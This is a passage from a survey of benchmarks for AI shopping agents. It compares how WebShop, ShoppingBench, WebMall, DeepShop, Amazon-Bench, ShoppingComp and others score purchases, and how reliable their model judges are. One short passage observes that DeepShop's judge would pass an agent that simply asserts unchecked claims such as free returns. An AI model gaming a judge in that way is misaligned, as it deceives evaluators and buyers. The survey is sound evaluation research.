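All of these audits check whether a task's scoring matches what its designers intended. That is the right way to find out whether the drive accepted as correct is really an SSD, and to replace it if it isn't, but it doesn't settle whether a buyer with 23 game cards should choose the larger holder. An auditor could change "best" to "smallest case that fits", which would be fairer to agents that had guessed differently but would remove the only part of the task that required judgment about what the buyer needs.

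Testing that judgment would require a different kind of check. The program could, for instance, accept several products but give a lower mark to one that costs much more for no benefit. Somebody would then have to decide what counts as a benefit, which is harder to justify than checking whether a postcode is correct. Zhou and colleagues avoided that problem by mostly setting tasks with one right answer, which was reasonable for testing whether an agent can operate a website.

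### Recent scores

Reported success rates have risen a lot since 2023, though they depend heavily on the set-up. Steel.dev, a company that sells browser software for agents, keeps a public list of results. In a copy from June 2026, the top system was WebTactix, which runs on the DeepSeek-V3.2 model and searches through possible plans before acting.

| Source | Who did the tasks | Tasks | Success rate |
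|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-4, best result in 2023 | 812 | 14.4% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Five computer science students | 170 | 78.2% |
| Steel.dev | WebTactix, by its developers' own count | 812 | 73.2% |
| Gan and colleagues | GPT-5.5 with written guidance, up to 25 steps | 165 | 30.9%, or 38.2% after human review |

WebTactix reports 74.3% because it leaves out 13 tasks. The gap between this result and GPT-5.5's is probably due more to the software and the step limit than to the models. Of GPT-5.5's 102 attempts that still counted as failures after the review, 32 failed mainly because the agent kept scrolling up and down without learning anything new. Guidance helped on some tasks, including the bruxism request, where it supplied a useful search query. That raises the score, but it also means that whoever wrote the guide did part of the shopping.

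Other papers change the test itself. *Surfer 2* (2025) has five copies of GPT-4.1 vote on whether an answer is correct. *Web$hell* (2026) runs 789 of the corrected tasks, because its researchers couldn't download the Wikipedia data that the other 23 need. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* uses 581 tasks, each on a single site. A difference of a few points between the scores in two such papers therefore means very little.

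The success rates in the table also combine shopping tasks with tasks on forums, maps and software projects. *Secure-CUA* sets aside 100 tasks for the shop, but at least 30 of them have a text answer. A score for those 100 tasks alone would therefore still mix purchases with questions about reviews and past orders, and an agent could do quite well on it while getting most of its orders wrong.

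## Benchmarks that add prices, vouchers and several shops

WebShop scores a purchase against a short list of attributes, and WebArena mostly compares it with one expected product. Four newer benchmarks keep automatic scoring but add more conditions to the request, such as a voucher with rules, the lowest price across several shops, a minimum customer rating or an exact number of items. Their builders argue that this makes the tests more like real shopping. The conditions make price harder to ignore, but the score still depends mostly on whether the agent followed the request.

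### Vouchers and budgets in ShoppingBench

*ShoppingBench* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) simulates a store using more than 2.5 million products from Lazada, an online marketplace in South-East Asia. Instead of clicking through pages, the agent uses six tools to search for products, read their details, run calculations, search the web, recommend products and end the task. It never places an order, so the products it recommends count as its choice.

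The requests start from products, as they did in WebShop, but a language model writes them. The team sampled products from the store, extracted details such as the title, attributes and delivery services, and had GPT-4.1 turn these into a shopper's message. This produced 3,310 requests, 900 of them for testing, of four kinds:

- finding a product from its attributes
- working out a fact and then finding a related product, such as a textbook on the subject a famous mathematician first studied
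- finding one shop that sells several products
- finding products that fit a budget with the help of a voucher

In the conference version of the paper, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) illustrate the voucher tasks with a request for a sunscreen and a foundation stick. The shopper has a budget of 103 and a voucher for 10% off orders above 83, with a maximum discount of 10. If the two products cost 112 together, 10% would be 11.20, but the cap limits the discount to 10, so the final price is 102, which is within budget. If they cost 114, the final price would be 104, which is over budget, but an agent that did not apply the cap would calculate 102.60 and wrongly accept the order.

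Another request is for four pet supplements, with a budget of 2,601 Philippine pesos. The voucher takes off 392 pesos if all the products come from the same shop and cost more than 2,368 together. GPT-4.1 chose these:

| Product | Price in pesos | From the same shop? |
|---|---|---|
| "Gold" supplement for pets | 576.72 | No |
| Multivitamin for cats | 599.00 | Yes |
| Bladder health supplement | 750.00 | Yes |
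| Protein supplement for dogs | 799.00 | Yes |
| Total | 2,724.72 | |
| Total after the voucher, as GPT-4.1 calculated it | 2,332.72 | |

The subtraction is right, but the gold supplement came from a different shop than the other three products, so the voucher wasn't valid. The shopper would have paid the full 2,724.72 pesos, which is 123.72 over budget. The other three products cost 2,148 together, too little to qualify for the voucher. A suitable fourth product from their shop would have worked if it cost more than 220 pesos and no more than 845.

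In one voucher example, a basket priced at 2,300 pesos gets no discount, while one priced at 2,400 costs 2,008. A shopper who always picks the cheapest item can therefore end up paying more. WebShop can't test whether an agent accounts for this, because it sells one item at a time.

### How ShoppingBench scores a basket

For each recommended product, the program calculates a relevance score:

> relevance = (1 if the title is similar enough to the target's + 1 if the price is in the allowed range + number of the target's features that the product has) ÷ (2 + number of features the target has)

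In a voucher task, the agent succeeds only if every product has a relevance of 1 and the total is within the budget. The total must refer to the price after any valid discount, since the 112 order would otherwise fail. The benchmark also reports average relevance, which gives partial credit.

The voucher tasks set a price ceiling, as WebShop does, though the voucher makes it harder to calculate. Any total below the ceiling earns the same mark, so the formula doesn't reward finding the optimal combination of products within a budget, which is how Wang and colleagues describe the task.

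The price range in ShoppingBench can also have a lower limit, so the benchmark can penalise a bargain, whereas WebShop simply gives no credit for one. One request is for women's jeans priced above 114 pesos, and another includes a crochet hook that costs more than 647. A shopper might avoid very cheap jeans because they expect poor quality, but it is hard to imagine anyone rejecting the same branded hook because a shop sells it for 600. Under the formula, an agent that chose the hook at that price would lose the price point.

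These price floors probably come from how the team made the requests. A model that turns a list of product details into a request can produce one that no real shopper would make. One request in the benchmark is for men's sandals in the colour "twist". GPT-4.1 found a black pair that matched the size, style, pattern and sale offer, and described black as a neutral alternative. The attempt failed because the target's listing gives its colour as "twist". The "gold" supplement is probably another example, since the target product's brand is K9 Gold.

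### What the voucher results measure

Wang and colleagues tested 17 agents, each built on a different language model. Overall success rates ranged from 10.9% for Gemma-3-4B to 48.2% for GPT-4.1. The table gives the rates for some of these agents and for a small model that the team trained on GPT-4.1's successful attempts.

| Model | One product | Fact, then product | Several products, one shop | Voucher and budget | Overall |
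|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 62.0% | 46.4% | 30.4% | 48.2% |
| o3-mini | 42.0% | 51.3% | 36.8% | 31.6% | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.2% | 44.0% | 37.2% | 24.4% | 39.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 48.0% | 51.3% | 37.6% | 24.0% | 39.0% |
| GPT-4o | 52.4% | 50.0% | 24.0% | 25.2% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.4% | 18.7% | 8.8% | 8.4% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 60.8% | 46.7% | 53.2% | 33.2% | 48.7% |

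These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their exact scores matter less than the pattern. The voucher tasks were the hardest for most models, but overspending doesn't explain most of GPT-4.1's failures. It stayed within budget in 82% of the voucher tasks and succeeded in only 30.4%, so in at least half of them it kept to the budget but failed because of its product selection. The 82% may slightly overstate how well it budgets, since an agent could pass the budget check by leaving out an expensive item.

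The team's review of 60 failed attempts by GPT-4.1 supports this reading, since missing or mismatched attributes were the largest cause of failure. A voucher task asks for up to four products, and each has to match in full. An agent with an independent 75% chance of getting each product right would get all four right only about 32% of the time. Much of the added difficulty therefore comes from having to match attributes for several products.

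However, planning a purchase with a voucher seems to be a partly separate skill from recognising a product, and an attribute score alone would not measure it. o3-mini, a model designed to reason at length before answering, was 17.6 points behind GPT-4.1 at finding one product but slightly ahead on voucher tasks. When GPT-4.1 acted without first writing out its reasoning, its rate of staying within the budget fell from 82% to 61.6%, while its success at finding a single product rose by two points.

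Some failures were errors in the benchmark's scoring. GPT-4.1 recommended two pairs of jeans that met every condition the shopper had named, but the program compared "high waist" with the target's label, "high", and marked the recommendation wrong. Wang and colleagues say there were only a few such errors. WebShop's designers found the same kind of error in 2022, but it has more places to occur in voucher tasks, where one badly worded label is enough to fail a whole four-product order.

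Three people also attempted 200 of the tasks. They did better than the agents but made mistakes on the harder types of task. Like WebShop's experts, they were following a written request rather than buying for themselves.

### Comparing four shops in WebMall

Vouchers complicate basket prices in ShoppingBench, but the agent still has only one marketplace to search. *WebMall* (Peeters, Steiner and colleagues, 2025) uses four simulated electronics shops with different layouts and categories. These shops contain 4,421 offers taken from real online shops, and the same product can appear in several of the simulated shops with different descriptions and prices.

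The benchmark has 91 tasks of 11 types. Domain experts wrote and cross-checked them, and the team refined the accepted answers after trial runs by agents and people. For most tasks, the agent must submit the web addresses of the right offers. A task counts as complete only if the agent submits every correct offer and nothing else.

The table shows completion rates for GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.6 Plus, two models from 2026. Both read a text version of each page. In the columns marked "with notes", the agent could also save what it had found as it moved between shops.

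| Task group | Task types | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 with notes | Qwen 3.6 Plus with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific products | Find all offers for a named product, or all that meet exact requirements | 69.3% | 65.2% | 68.9% |
| Vague searches | Meet vague requirements, find a cheaper substitute, find compatible products | 64.4% | 54.7% | 43.9% |
| Cheapest offers | Find the lowest price for a named product, exact requirements or vague requirements | 54.4% | 63.3% | 54.4% |
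| Cart and checkout | Add offers to the cart, or complete an order | 100% | 100% | 85.7% |
| Whole purchase | Find the cheapest offer and buy it | 62.5% | 75.0% | 75.0% |

GPT-5.4 completed every order when the product was already identified, but it failed more than a third of the cheapest-offer tasks, even with notes. At least in these shops, choosing the right offer is now harder for a model like GPT-5.4 than operating the website.

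The smaller differences are less reliable. Each type has only about eight tasks, so a single task can change that type's result by roughly 12 points.

WebMall handles price better than WebShop or ShoppingBench because only the cheapest suitable offer is correct, so an agent can't pass by staying under a generous limit. But, as in WebShop, the score doesn't reflect how much a mistake would cost. The tasks also treat offers as interchangeable once they meet the requirements, whereas a person buying a graphics card might pay slightly more at a shop with a better returns policy.

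The search also costs money. GPT-5.4 with notes cost an average of $0.56 per task and took nearly three minutes. That is worth paying to save $30 on a phone, but not to save 20 cents on a cable. The scores don't include this cost, which Peeters and colleagues report separately.

Requests to "find all offers" test something slightly different from shopping. On the vague searches, GPT-5.4 without notes completed 64.4% of the tasks, but about 88% of the offers it submitted were correct, and it found about 83% of the correct ones. Someone who wants a compact keyboard for working away from home needs only one good suggestion. An agent that lists four suitable keyboards and misses a fifth fails the task, even though it has probably served that buyer well.

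Unlike the earlier benchmarks, WebMall also scores substitutes directly. In one type of task, the agent receives a link to a product and has to find the cheapest alternative. The accepted answers can include products with a different brand and title, which WebShop's type factor might have penalised. In these tasks, however, the buyer has already agreed to an alternative. Outside the benchmark, the agent often has to make the most delicate decision itself, which is whether to suggest an alternative when the buyer has named a particular product.

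The compatibility tasks come closest to checking whether the agent meets a buyer's need. If someone asks for a processor that works with their motherboard, the agent has to find out which ones fit, and the wrong one would be useless at any price. Experts can verify the answer because compatibility is a technical fact. Whether a keyboard is "best suited" to a laptop user is more a matter of opinion, so the benchmark has to use the experts' list in place of the buyer's own judgment.

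### Harder requests on live sites

Simulated shops let researchers repeat a test exactly, but they cover few of the layouts, policies and products that agents meet elsewhere. *ShopGym*, a framework for turning live shops into simulated ones, describes this as a trade-off, since live shops are realistic but keep changing. *DeepShop* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on live shopping sites.

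The team started with 50 shopping requests from two earlier benchmarks and had GPT-4o write similar ones for other kinds of products. GPT-4o then rewrote each request five times, adding a randomly chosen type of condition in each round. It could add:

- an attribute, such as a brand, colour or price range
- a filter, such as at least 4.5 stars, 500 reviews or free returns
- a sorting preference, such as the lowest price or the highest rating

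This produced 600 requests, and the team selected and checked 150 of them. Requests with zero or one addition count as easy, those with two or three as medium, and those with four or five as hard.

To score an attempt, GPT-4o splits the request into its attributes, filters and sorting preference, then judges separately whether the agent satisfied each part. Under a fixed rule, the agent succeeds only if it satisfied every part that appears in the request.

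A request for a green Xbox controller rated above four stars, at the lowest price, combines an attribute, a filter and a sorting requirement. If the agent chooses a green controller with 4.3 stars when a cheaper one also qualifies, it passes on attributes and filters but fails on sorting, and so fails overall.

| System | Attributes | Filters | Sorting | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with one Google search | 7.3% | 6.0% | 4.5% | 7.3% |
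| SeeAct | 52.0% | 22.4% | 20.5% | 10.7% |
| WebVoyager | 40.7% | 38.0% | 23.9% | 16.0% |
| Browser Use | 36.0% | 34.3% | 30.7% | 32.0% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 53.3% | 44.0% | 52.9% | 30.0% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 60.0% | 46.2% | 58.8% | 30.0% |

The test compared three web agents, SeeAct, WebVoyager and Browser Use, all running on GPT-4o. SeeAct matched attributes best but had the lowest overall success rate, while Browser Use, the worst at matching attributes, succeeded three times as often. A benchmark that scored only attributes would have ranked the agents in the opposite order, which is good evidence that the extra conditions measure something that attribute matching doesn't.

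However, these benchmarks partly measure skill with website controls. One agent had to find cameras between $100 and $300 but couldn't drag the price slider, so it clicked "Go" with the range unchanged. That would frustrate a buyer, but it is little evidence of how well the agent judges value.

A sorting preference can also conflict with good judgment. Here the agent must choose an Xbox controller rated 4.1 at $40 over one rated 4.8 at $41. WebArena's rule of buying the highest-rated product has the same problem.

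Unlike ShoppingBench, DeepShop has no target product, so any product that meets the conditions can pass. This avoids the problem of similar products with differently worded titles, but it makes the score depend on the model judge.

### Checking DeepShop's judge

To check GPT-4o's judgments, Lyu and colleagues had a person review 50 of WebVoyager's attempts. The person and GPT-4o agreed on 84% of the decisions about attributes, 80% about filters, 82% about sorting and 86% about overall success. The team concludes that the automatic evaluation is reliable.

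The 86% agreement may be weak evidence that GPT-4o can recognise a good purchase. GPT-4o judged WebVoyager successful on only 16% of all requests. If the person passed a similar share of the 50 attempts, a judge that marked every attempt as a failure would have agreed with the person about 84% of the time, nearly as often as GPT-4o did. To show that GPT-4o can recognise a good purchase, the researchers would need to report how often it agreed with the person on the successes alone. The agreement figure for attributes is more informative, because WebVoyager passed that part much more often.

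Seven disagreements in 50 also matter when the scores are this low. The true success rate could be far below 16% if most of them were failures that GPT-4o had passed, or almost double that if most were successes it had marked as failures. One reviewer is too few to tell whether the disagreements reflect the judge's mistakes or the reviewer's.

The judge's instructions have another weakness. GPT-4o should trust the screenshots if they contradict the agent's answer, but it should also believe any claim in the answer that no screenshot shows. An agent could therefore pass by stating that a product has free returns without checking.

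The deep research systems search many pages and write a report. The team couldn't see their intermediate steps, so people checked their answers to 30 requests by hand. In one case, OpenAI's system recommended a dress in a medium and described its returns policy, but the product page offered only large and XX-large. A person caught the error by opening the link, which a judge that accepted unverified claims might have missed.

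### Account tasks and harmful mistakes

The three benchmarks so far treat a wrong purchase only as lost marks. *A Functionality-Grounded Benchmark for Evaluating Web Agents in E-commerce Domains* (Zhang, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) separates failures that harm the customer from those that don't. Its benchmark, Amazon-Bench, has 400 requests on the live Amazon site. Besides finding and buying products, they include adding an address, managing a wish list and setting up automatic top-ups for a gift card.

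A model judge classifies each attempt as a success, a benign failure, such as not adding an address, or a harmful failure, such as adding a wrong one. The judge's labels matched a human reviewer's on 92.5% of 120 attempts.

GPT-4.1 had the highest overall success rate, at 59.75%, and caused harm in 4.75% of its attempts. On tasks that involved acting on a product, such as buying it or adding it to the cart, it caused harm in 15.6% of attempts. These harmful attempts made up over two-fifths of its failures on such tasks. A success rate alone counts them the same as attempts that failed without changing anything.

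In one Amazon-Bench attempt, the customer asked for one Coach shoulder bag. An agent running on Claude 3.7 added it to the cart from the search results, didn't notice, then opened the product page and added it again. A check only for the right bag in the cart would have passed this attempt, but Amazon-Bench marks it as harmful, so the benchmark accounts for at least one kind of quantity mistake. Marking harmful outcomes also corrects a weakness in WebShop, where a bad purchase never scores lower than no purchase.

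Harm here still means departing from the request, so an agent asked for "a blue Sony wireless headphone" can succeed by choosing an expensive pair when a cheaper one would do as well. Most buyers would care about that at least as much as about a second bag in the cart, which they can remove before paying.

### Are these benchmarks closer to real shopping?

They are closer in some ways, but the table shows that the progress is uneven.

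| Benchmark | Price | Quantity | Substitutes | Buyer's need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShoppingBench | Total must fit the budget after any voucher | Every product on the list must be there, but pack size and number of units aren't judged | Must have all the target's features and a similar title | Assumed to be in the request |
| WebMall | Must be the lowest in tasks that ask for the cheapest offer | Not judged | Scored when the request asks for an alternative | Partly scored through vague requests and compatibility |
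| DeepShop | Scored when the request gives a range or asks for the lowest price | Only what the request specifies | Any product that meets the conditions | Assumed to be in the request |
| Amazon-Bench | Only what the request specifies | A wrong number of items can count as harm | Any product that fits the request | Assumed to be in the request |

The benchmarks have improved most in how they handle price. An agent now has to add up a basket, apply a discount or compare offers, as real shoppers do. But none of the scoring rules account for whether a larger pack costs less per item, a comparison that later choice experiments test directly. The benchmarks mostly treat quantity as a matter of following instructions, so an agent told to buy one of something passes if it buys exactly one, even if the buyer will need another next week.

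The builders also tend to treat difficulty and realism as the same thing. DeepShop's instructions to GPT-4o call for requests that are reasonable but "a bit harder to handle". The added difficulty is clear from web agents' average success rate, which fell from 28.5% on easy requests to about 10% on hard ones. But to show that the harder requests are more realistic, the team would have to compare them with what people actually ask for, and adding conditions in a random sequence is unlikely to reproduce that. Real requests may well be complicated, but they may also be short and leave most of the work to the agent.

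*AgenticShop* (2026) argues that these benchmarks remain confined to finding products or navigating within predefined platforms, while real shoppers explore more widely. *EComAgentBench* (2026) objects that ShoppingBench puts nearly everything the shopper wants in the request and generates its tasks without independent validation. The second criticism seems more serious for judging a purchase, because an agent that has to discover an unstated requirement must think about the buyer, while one that searches the whole web may still only be matching a list.

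The earlier argument for checking stated requirements in WebShop also applies here. Results from all four benchmarks suggest that agents still broke explicit conditions often enough to make the test worthwhile. An agent that did well on ShoppingBench would serve a buyer who really has a fixed budget and a voucher well.

But adding conditions can't by itself turn attribute matching into a test of judgment, because each new condition leaves the agent with one less decision to make. When a request doesn't mention reviews, a careful agent has to decide whether to read them and how much they matter. If the request specifies 4.5 stars and 500 reviews, its writer has already made those decisions, and the agent only has to apply a filter.

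## Benchmarks that start from the buyer's need

In a second group of benchmarks, the request leaves some of the buyer's requirements unstated. For example, the buyer asks for a rice cooker for a family of three or four, and the agent has to work out that this calls for a capacity of about three litres. The benchmark's builders work out these requirements in advance and list them in a rubric, and a judge marks each one as met or not met.

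### From a situation to a rubric

The rice cooker example comes from *ShoppingComp* (Tou, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark by researchers at ByteDance. It has 145 questions covering 558 scenarios, which are the situations a product has to handle. Thirty-five experts spent more than 1,000 hours on the questions, and 15 annotators spent at least another 3,000 hours checking answers and collecting evidence. An earlier version had 120 tasks and 1,026 scenarios, so other accounts may give different figures.

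In one question, the buyer plays fast shooting games, streams them and edits the footage. They need a monitor that connects to a console, a PC and a laptop at once, is usable in strong afternoon sun and fits on a desk 60 cm deep. They also want clear motion, for which the rubric requires at least 120 frames a second from the console, at least 144 from the PC and a response time of no more than 2 milliseconds.

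Experts and language models both draft such requirements, and annotators check each one. The team then gathers candidate products and looks for evidence, such as an official specification or a trusted review, that each product meets every requirement. For a question about a gaming mouse, only 3 of 34 candidates met them all.

The agent sees the question but not the rubric. It searches the open web, names every product it thinks is suitable and explains why.

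*AgenticShop* starts from the purchase histories of people who have written at least 100 Amazon reviews. It identifies the type of product each person bought most often, and GPT-5-mini uses the relevant purchases and reviews to write a description of the person's tastes and limits for the agent and a checklist of about 20 items for the judge. The checklist covers brand, price, customer reviews, function, appearance, and the seller and delivery.

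The 350 tasks range from finding a named product to browsing with no request. The agent works on live sites and returns product links. A program takes screenshots of each page, a model extracts the product's details from them, and GPT-5-mini checks whether the product satisfies each item. The score is the average share of items satisfied.

### Whose needs are these?

Many of the needs in these benchmarks still begin with a product. Experts wrote 42 of ShoppingComp's questions from their experience of what customers want. For another 55, including the one about the monitor, the team chose products with detailed specifications, extracted attributes such as size and power, and had a model write a question expressing the intention behind them. The gamer with the sunny room was therefore probably invented to fit a monitor's specifications. The other 48 questions test whether an agent notices a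 safety hazard, such as putting a steel baking pan in a microwave. Experts noticed the hazard 77% of the time, and every system did so less than 40% of the time.

A question written from a product can still be useful. The agent has to infer from the sunny room that the buyer needs a screen that handles glare, and WebShop tasks rarely required that much inference. But a question written this way can only include needs that some product's specification already covers.

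The same is true of Shopping Companion Bench, which Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba describe in *Shopping Companion*. They selected products from 1.3 million on Lazada and had a language model divide each product's features into those the shopper wants and those that don't matter. The model then wrote a past conversation in which the shopper confirms the wanted features. Under the model's instructions, the shopper can't propose features and only responds to those the assistant brings up.

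The team mixed this conversation with unrelated ones about recipes, the weather or birthday plans, for an average of 56 conversations per history. The shopper later asks for a product by type only, so the agent has to find the old conversation to learn the rest.

People expect an assistant to remember what they have told it, so this tests something useful that the earlier benchmarks left out. But the team removed or rewrote any conflicting preferences. Real histories contain presents for other people, mistakes and changes of mind, and a good assistant would need to notice when an old preference no longer applies.

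AgenticShop comes closest to representing real buyers, because each history contains products that someone paid for. But the checklist is GPT-5-mini's interpretation of that person. Someone who has bought five pairs of cheap headphones may like cheap headphones, or may have kept replacing pairs that disappointed them. The reviews should help the model tell the difference, but they don't establish what the person needs now.

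Other builders make up the shopper entirely. *ShopperBench*, by Ling, Yuan and colleagues, adds types of shopper to WebShop's tasks, such as price-conscious planners and trend-seeking explorers. A benchmark could then count different purchases as right for different people, but this relies on the builder's idea of how a price-conscious person shops.

### A charger with twelve requirements

*EComAgentBench*, from the online marketplace Shopee, splits the buyer's requirements among the request, a saved profile that the agent has to open, and answers that the agent gets only by asking the right questions. Each of its 662 tasks has about ten requirements and uses real products and reviews from Amazon. The agent can take up to 100 steps and ask up to ten questions, and must then recommend exactly one product.

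One task is to find a wireless charger. These are its 12 requirements:

| Where the agent finds them | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Request | Is a wireless charger; fits a "Google LG Nexus4"; has "2-COIN" as its operating system; has a micro-USB connector; stands on a table; has a particular list of special features; reviews say it charges a phone standing up or lying down; reviews say its angle is adjustable |
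| Profile | Works with smartphones; is black |
| Answers to questions | Has an average rating of at least 3.5 stars; connects by USB |

A program set these requirements from the details of one charger before a language model wrote the request. Some are plausible needs, but others are just details carried over from the listing. A charger has no operating system, and "2-COIN" is a catalogue error that the builders kept so that every requirement would match the data. The request also describes micro-USB as an "older one-way trapezoidal cord connector" instead of naming it, so the agent has to work out the attribute from a phrase a buyer wouldn't use.

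The profile describes a logistics coordinator in Chicago who climbs, plays the guitar, takes the train to work and owns a cat. The builders added these details as distractions, and only the two product preferences affect the score. A human assistant, however, might suggest something portable because the buyer commutes by train.

GPT-5.4 completed the task in 32 steps. It opened the profile and asked five questions. The first four, including one about whether black was essential or only preferred, revealed nothing. The fifth asked whether reviews had to mention charging in both positions, and the shopper replied that the charger should have at least 3.5 stars. This was presumably because the question contained the word "reviews", which triggers that answer.

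The agent then found a black charger whose listing matched the request. It checked that the rating was 3.7 and searched the reviews until it found customers who had used it in several positions. The agent never learned that the shopper wanted USB, but the charger had USB anyway and met all 12 requirements.

The question about black was a good one, because a buyer who merely preferred black might accept a grey charger with better reviews. But the scripted shopper couldn't say so, and the rubric treats the colour as essential. The script does ensure that every agent gets the same answer to the same question. The builders examined 651 well-aimed questions and found that only 24 failed to trigger the right reply, but those questions were about the hidden requirements. The script has no replies about which requirements the buyer would give up.

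### How well agents met the requirements

An agent completes an EComAgentBench task if it recommends the original product or another that meets every requirement. The table gives results for five of the seven models tested.

| Model | Tasks completed | Requirements met: request | Requirements met: profile | Requirements met: answers | Questions asked per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.1% | 80.6% | 72.8% | 68.6% | 0.3 |
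| GPT-5.4 | 47.0% | 88.1% | 69.8% | 70.9% | 3.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 46.4% | 79.9% | 63.2% | 64.1% | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 31.6% | 82.1% | 56.6% | 60.2% | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 19.5% | 68.8% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 2.0 |

Every model met fewer of the hidden requirements than of the ones stated in the request. Some of the gap may be because the request gives the type of product, which is hard to get wrong. But almost every model opened the profile, so the agents often had the information and didn't use it.

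The seven models also did worse when the request hinted at more requirements instead of stating them. Their average completion rate was 51.8% when the request hinted at one requirement or none, and 27.2% when it hinted at three or more.

An agent can meet a hidden requirement without discovering it, though. Each task has two requirements that only a question can reveal, and Opus asked 0.3 questions per task. If each question revealed one requirement, Opus would have learned at most about 15% of them, yet it met 68.6%. This is probably because the other requirements often narrow the search to a single product, so an agent that finds it meets the hidden requirements without asking about them. The original product made up 95.5% of the models' correct answers. A stricter test would offer two products that both fit the request and differ only in what the buyer hasn't said.

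ShoppingComp scores the recommended products by comparing them with the team's list of suitable products and by calculating the share of requirements that each recommendation meets. A model judge checks the written advice to see whether the agent recognised the buyer's scenarios and gave accurate, logical reasons.

| Who answered | Recommendations on the list | Share of the list found | Requirements met | Valid reasons |
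|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 38.5% | 24.6% | 68.2% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13.5% | 26.0% | 52.1% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.3% | 16.4% | 57.1% | 88.0% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 21.2% | 24.4% | 62.4% | 87.7% |

Tou and colleagues combine the first two columns into one score, which is 30.0% for experts and 17.8% for GPT-5.2. The model found about as much of the list as the experts did, but it also recommended many more products that weren't on it, which a buyer would have to sort through. Its reasons were as good as the experts', so a well-argued recommendation may still be for an unsuitable product.

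The scores are low partly because the team removed questions with more than ten suitable products and questions that most of the tested agents could answer. GPT-5.2's score of 17.8% is therefore a poor guide to how often it would fail an ordinary shopper.

The experts' results also raise a doubt about the list. About three in five of their recommendations weren't on it, and on average their choices missed almost a third of the requirements. Some of these were probably mistakes. Others may have been sensible compromises, such as a monitor that meets every requirement except rotation, but the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

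In AgenticShop, the best systems satisfied only about 38% of the checklist when asked for a named product, and 21% when they had to browse without a request. Many of the failures were basic. About a quarter of ChatGPT Search's recommendations led to pages that didn't exist or didn't show a product. About 70% of the price failures were products over the buyer's budget.

When the request gave the full name of a product from the buyer's own purchase history, Claude Sonnet 4 with web search found the right brand and type of product 86% of the time. It still satisfied only 37.9% of the checklist, or 44.5% when every link worked. Since the agent usually found the brand and type the buyer had chosen but missed more than half of the checklist, the buyer's own purchase might miss much of it too. Scoring those purchases against the checklist would show how high a score is realistic.

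On Shopping Companion Bench, GPT-5 succeeded on 75% of requests for one product and 54% of requests for several products with a voucher and a budget. Yu and colleagues name two main sources of failure. The agent sometimes invents a preference early on, which misdirects the rest of its search, and it often fails to check that a product has the features the shopper wants. For instance, it may call a product safe for pets based on its title, without opening the details.

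The second source is much larger. Of 69 failures the team analysed, 27 involved unchecked features and 11 involved products from different shops, which made the voucher invalid. Only seven involved invented preferences, and another seven came from skipping necessary steps, such as reading the old conversation in full. When the team gave GPT-5 the right conversations, its average success rate rose from 64.5% to 79%, so better memory would help, but about one task in five would still fail.

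### How far judges agree with people

All four benchmarks use a language model as a judge, though EComAgentBench depends on it least. Recommending the original product counts as correct whatever the judge decides, and nearly all correct answers do this. For GPT-5.4, its builders also checked all 17 alternative products the judge accepted and found each met every requirement.

AgenticShop compared its model judge with two people on 50 cases using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.73 between the judge and the people, and 0.77 between the two people. Agreement was highest on brand (0.79) and lowest on reviews (0.67) and price (0.69), perhaps because delivery charges and product variants make the true price hard to establish. When the judge had only the link and screenshots, without the extracted product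 details, its agreement with people fell to 0.44.

In Shopping Companion Bench, the judge agreed with the human consensus on 95% of 200 cases. GPT-5 was both the judge and the top-ranked agent, so it might have favored its own work. But four other models also ranked it first when they acted as judges, giving it success rates between 58.5% and 66.5%, though they didn't all agree on which agent came second.

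ShoppingComp's judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with people on 81% of individual product requirements. It agreed with them 94.5% of the time on the written advice, but most of the reasons given there were valid, so a judge that passed everything would also have done well. DeepShop's judge benefited from a similar imbalance.

The choice of judge can change a score considerably. GPT-5's recommendations were scored as meeting 48.7% of ShoppingComp's requirements when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge, but 36.6% when DeepSeek-V3.2 was. This difference is larger than the gap between the experts and Gemini 3 Pro. Every judge ranked the three agents in this comparison in the same order, and GPT-5 even rated Gemini's recommendations above its own. Rankings from such a benchmark therefore seem more reliable than the percentages.

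Like the hand-scoring of WebShop, these comparisons test whether a product meets a requirement, not whether the requirement is sensible.

AgenticShop does have one check based on buyers' own ratings. GPT-5-mini used the checklist to decide which of two products suited a person better, where that person had rated one high and the other low. It chose the higher-rated product in 81% of 250 cases, where guessing would give 50%. When it had only the request, it chose the higher-rated product 54% of the time.

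This is the best evidence in the group that a rubric can reflect what a buyer values, because it uses the buyer's own verdict. It may be too favourable, since the checklists and the test products came from the same purchase histories, and a checklist may already have included what the person thought of those products. Testing only on purchases made after the checklist was written would remove this problem.

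### Is a rubric only a longer attribute list?

Tou and colleagues describe rubrics as a layer of reasoning that connects a buyer's situation to combinations of product attributes. *EComAgentBench* argues that real requirements are often unstated, scattered and dependent on evidence, so an agent has to reason about them and not just match products.

This is a good answer as far as the agent's work is concerned. The agent must work out what capacity a family of four needs before it can filter rice cookers by capacity, whereas a DeepShop request would include the capacity. But the judge still checks the agent's choice against a list of required properties, so whether the benchmark measures good buying depends on which properties are listed.

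The items about use are the clearest improvement. WebShop counts a shoe as waterproof if the seller says it is, while the charger task requires customer reviews saying that the product charges a phone in both positions. Agents did worst on these review items, meeting between 34% and 67% of them. The main difficulty was finding the evidence. In 104 failures where the agent had found some reviews of the product, only 28 of the retrieved texts supported the claim it needed to check.

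The monitor's requirements also come from an intended use, but they replace it with fixed limits. A screen with a 3-millisecond response time fails, even if this buyer would never notice the difference. The expert who set the limit made a judgment about the buyer, and the agent gets credit only for reaching the same judgment.

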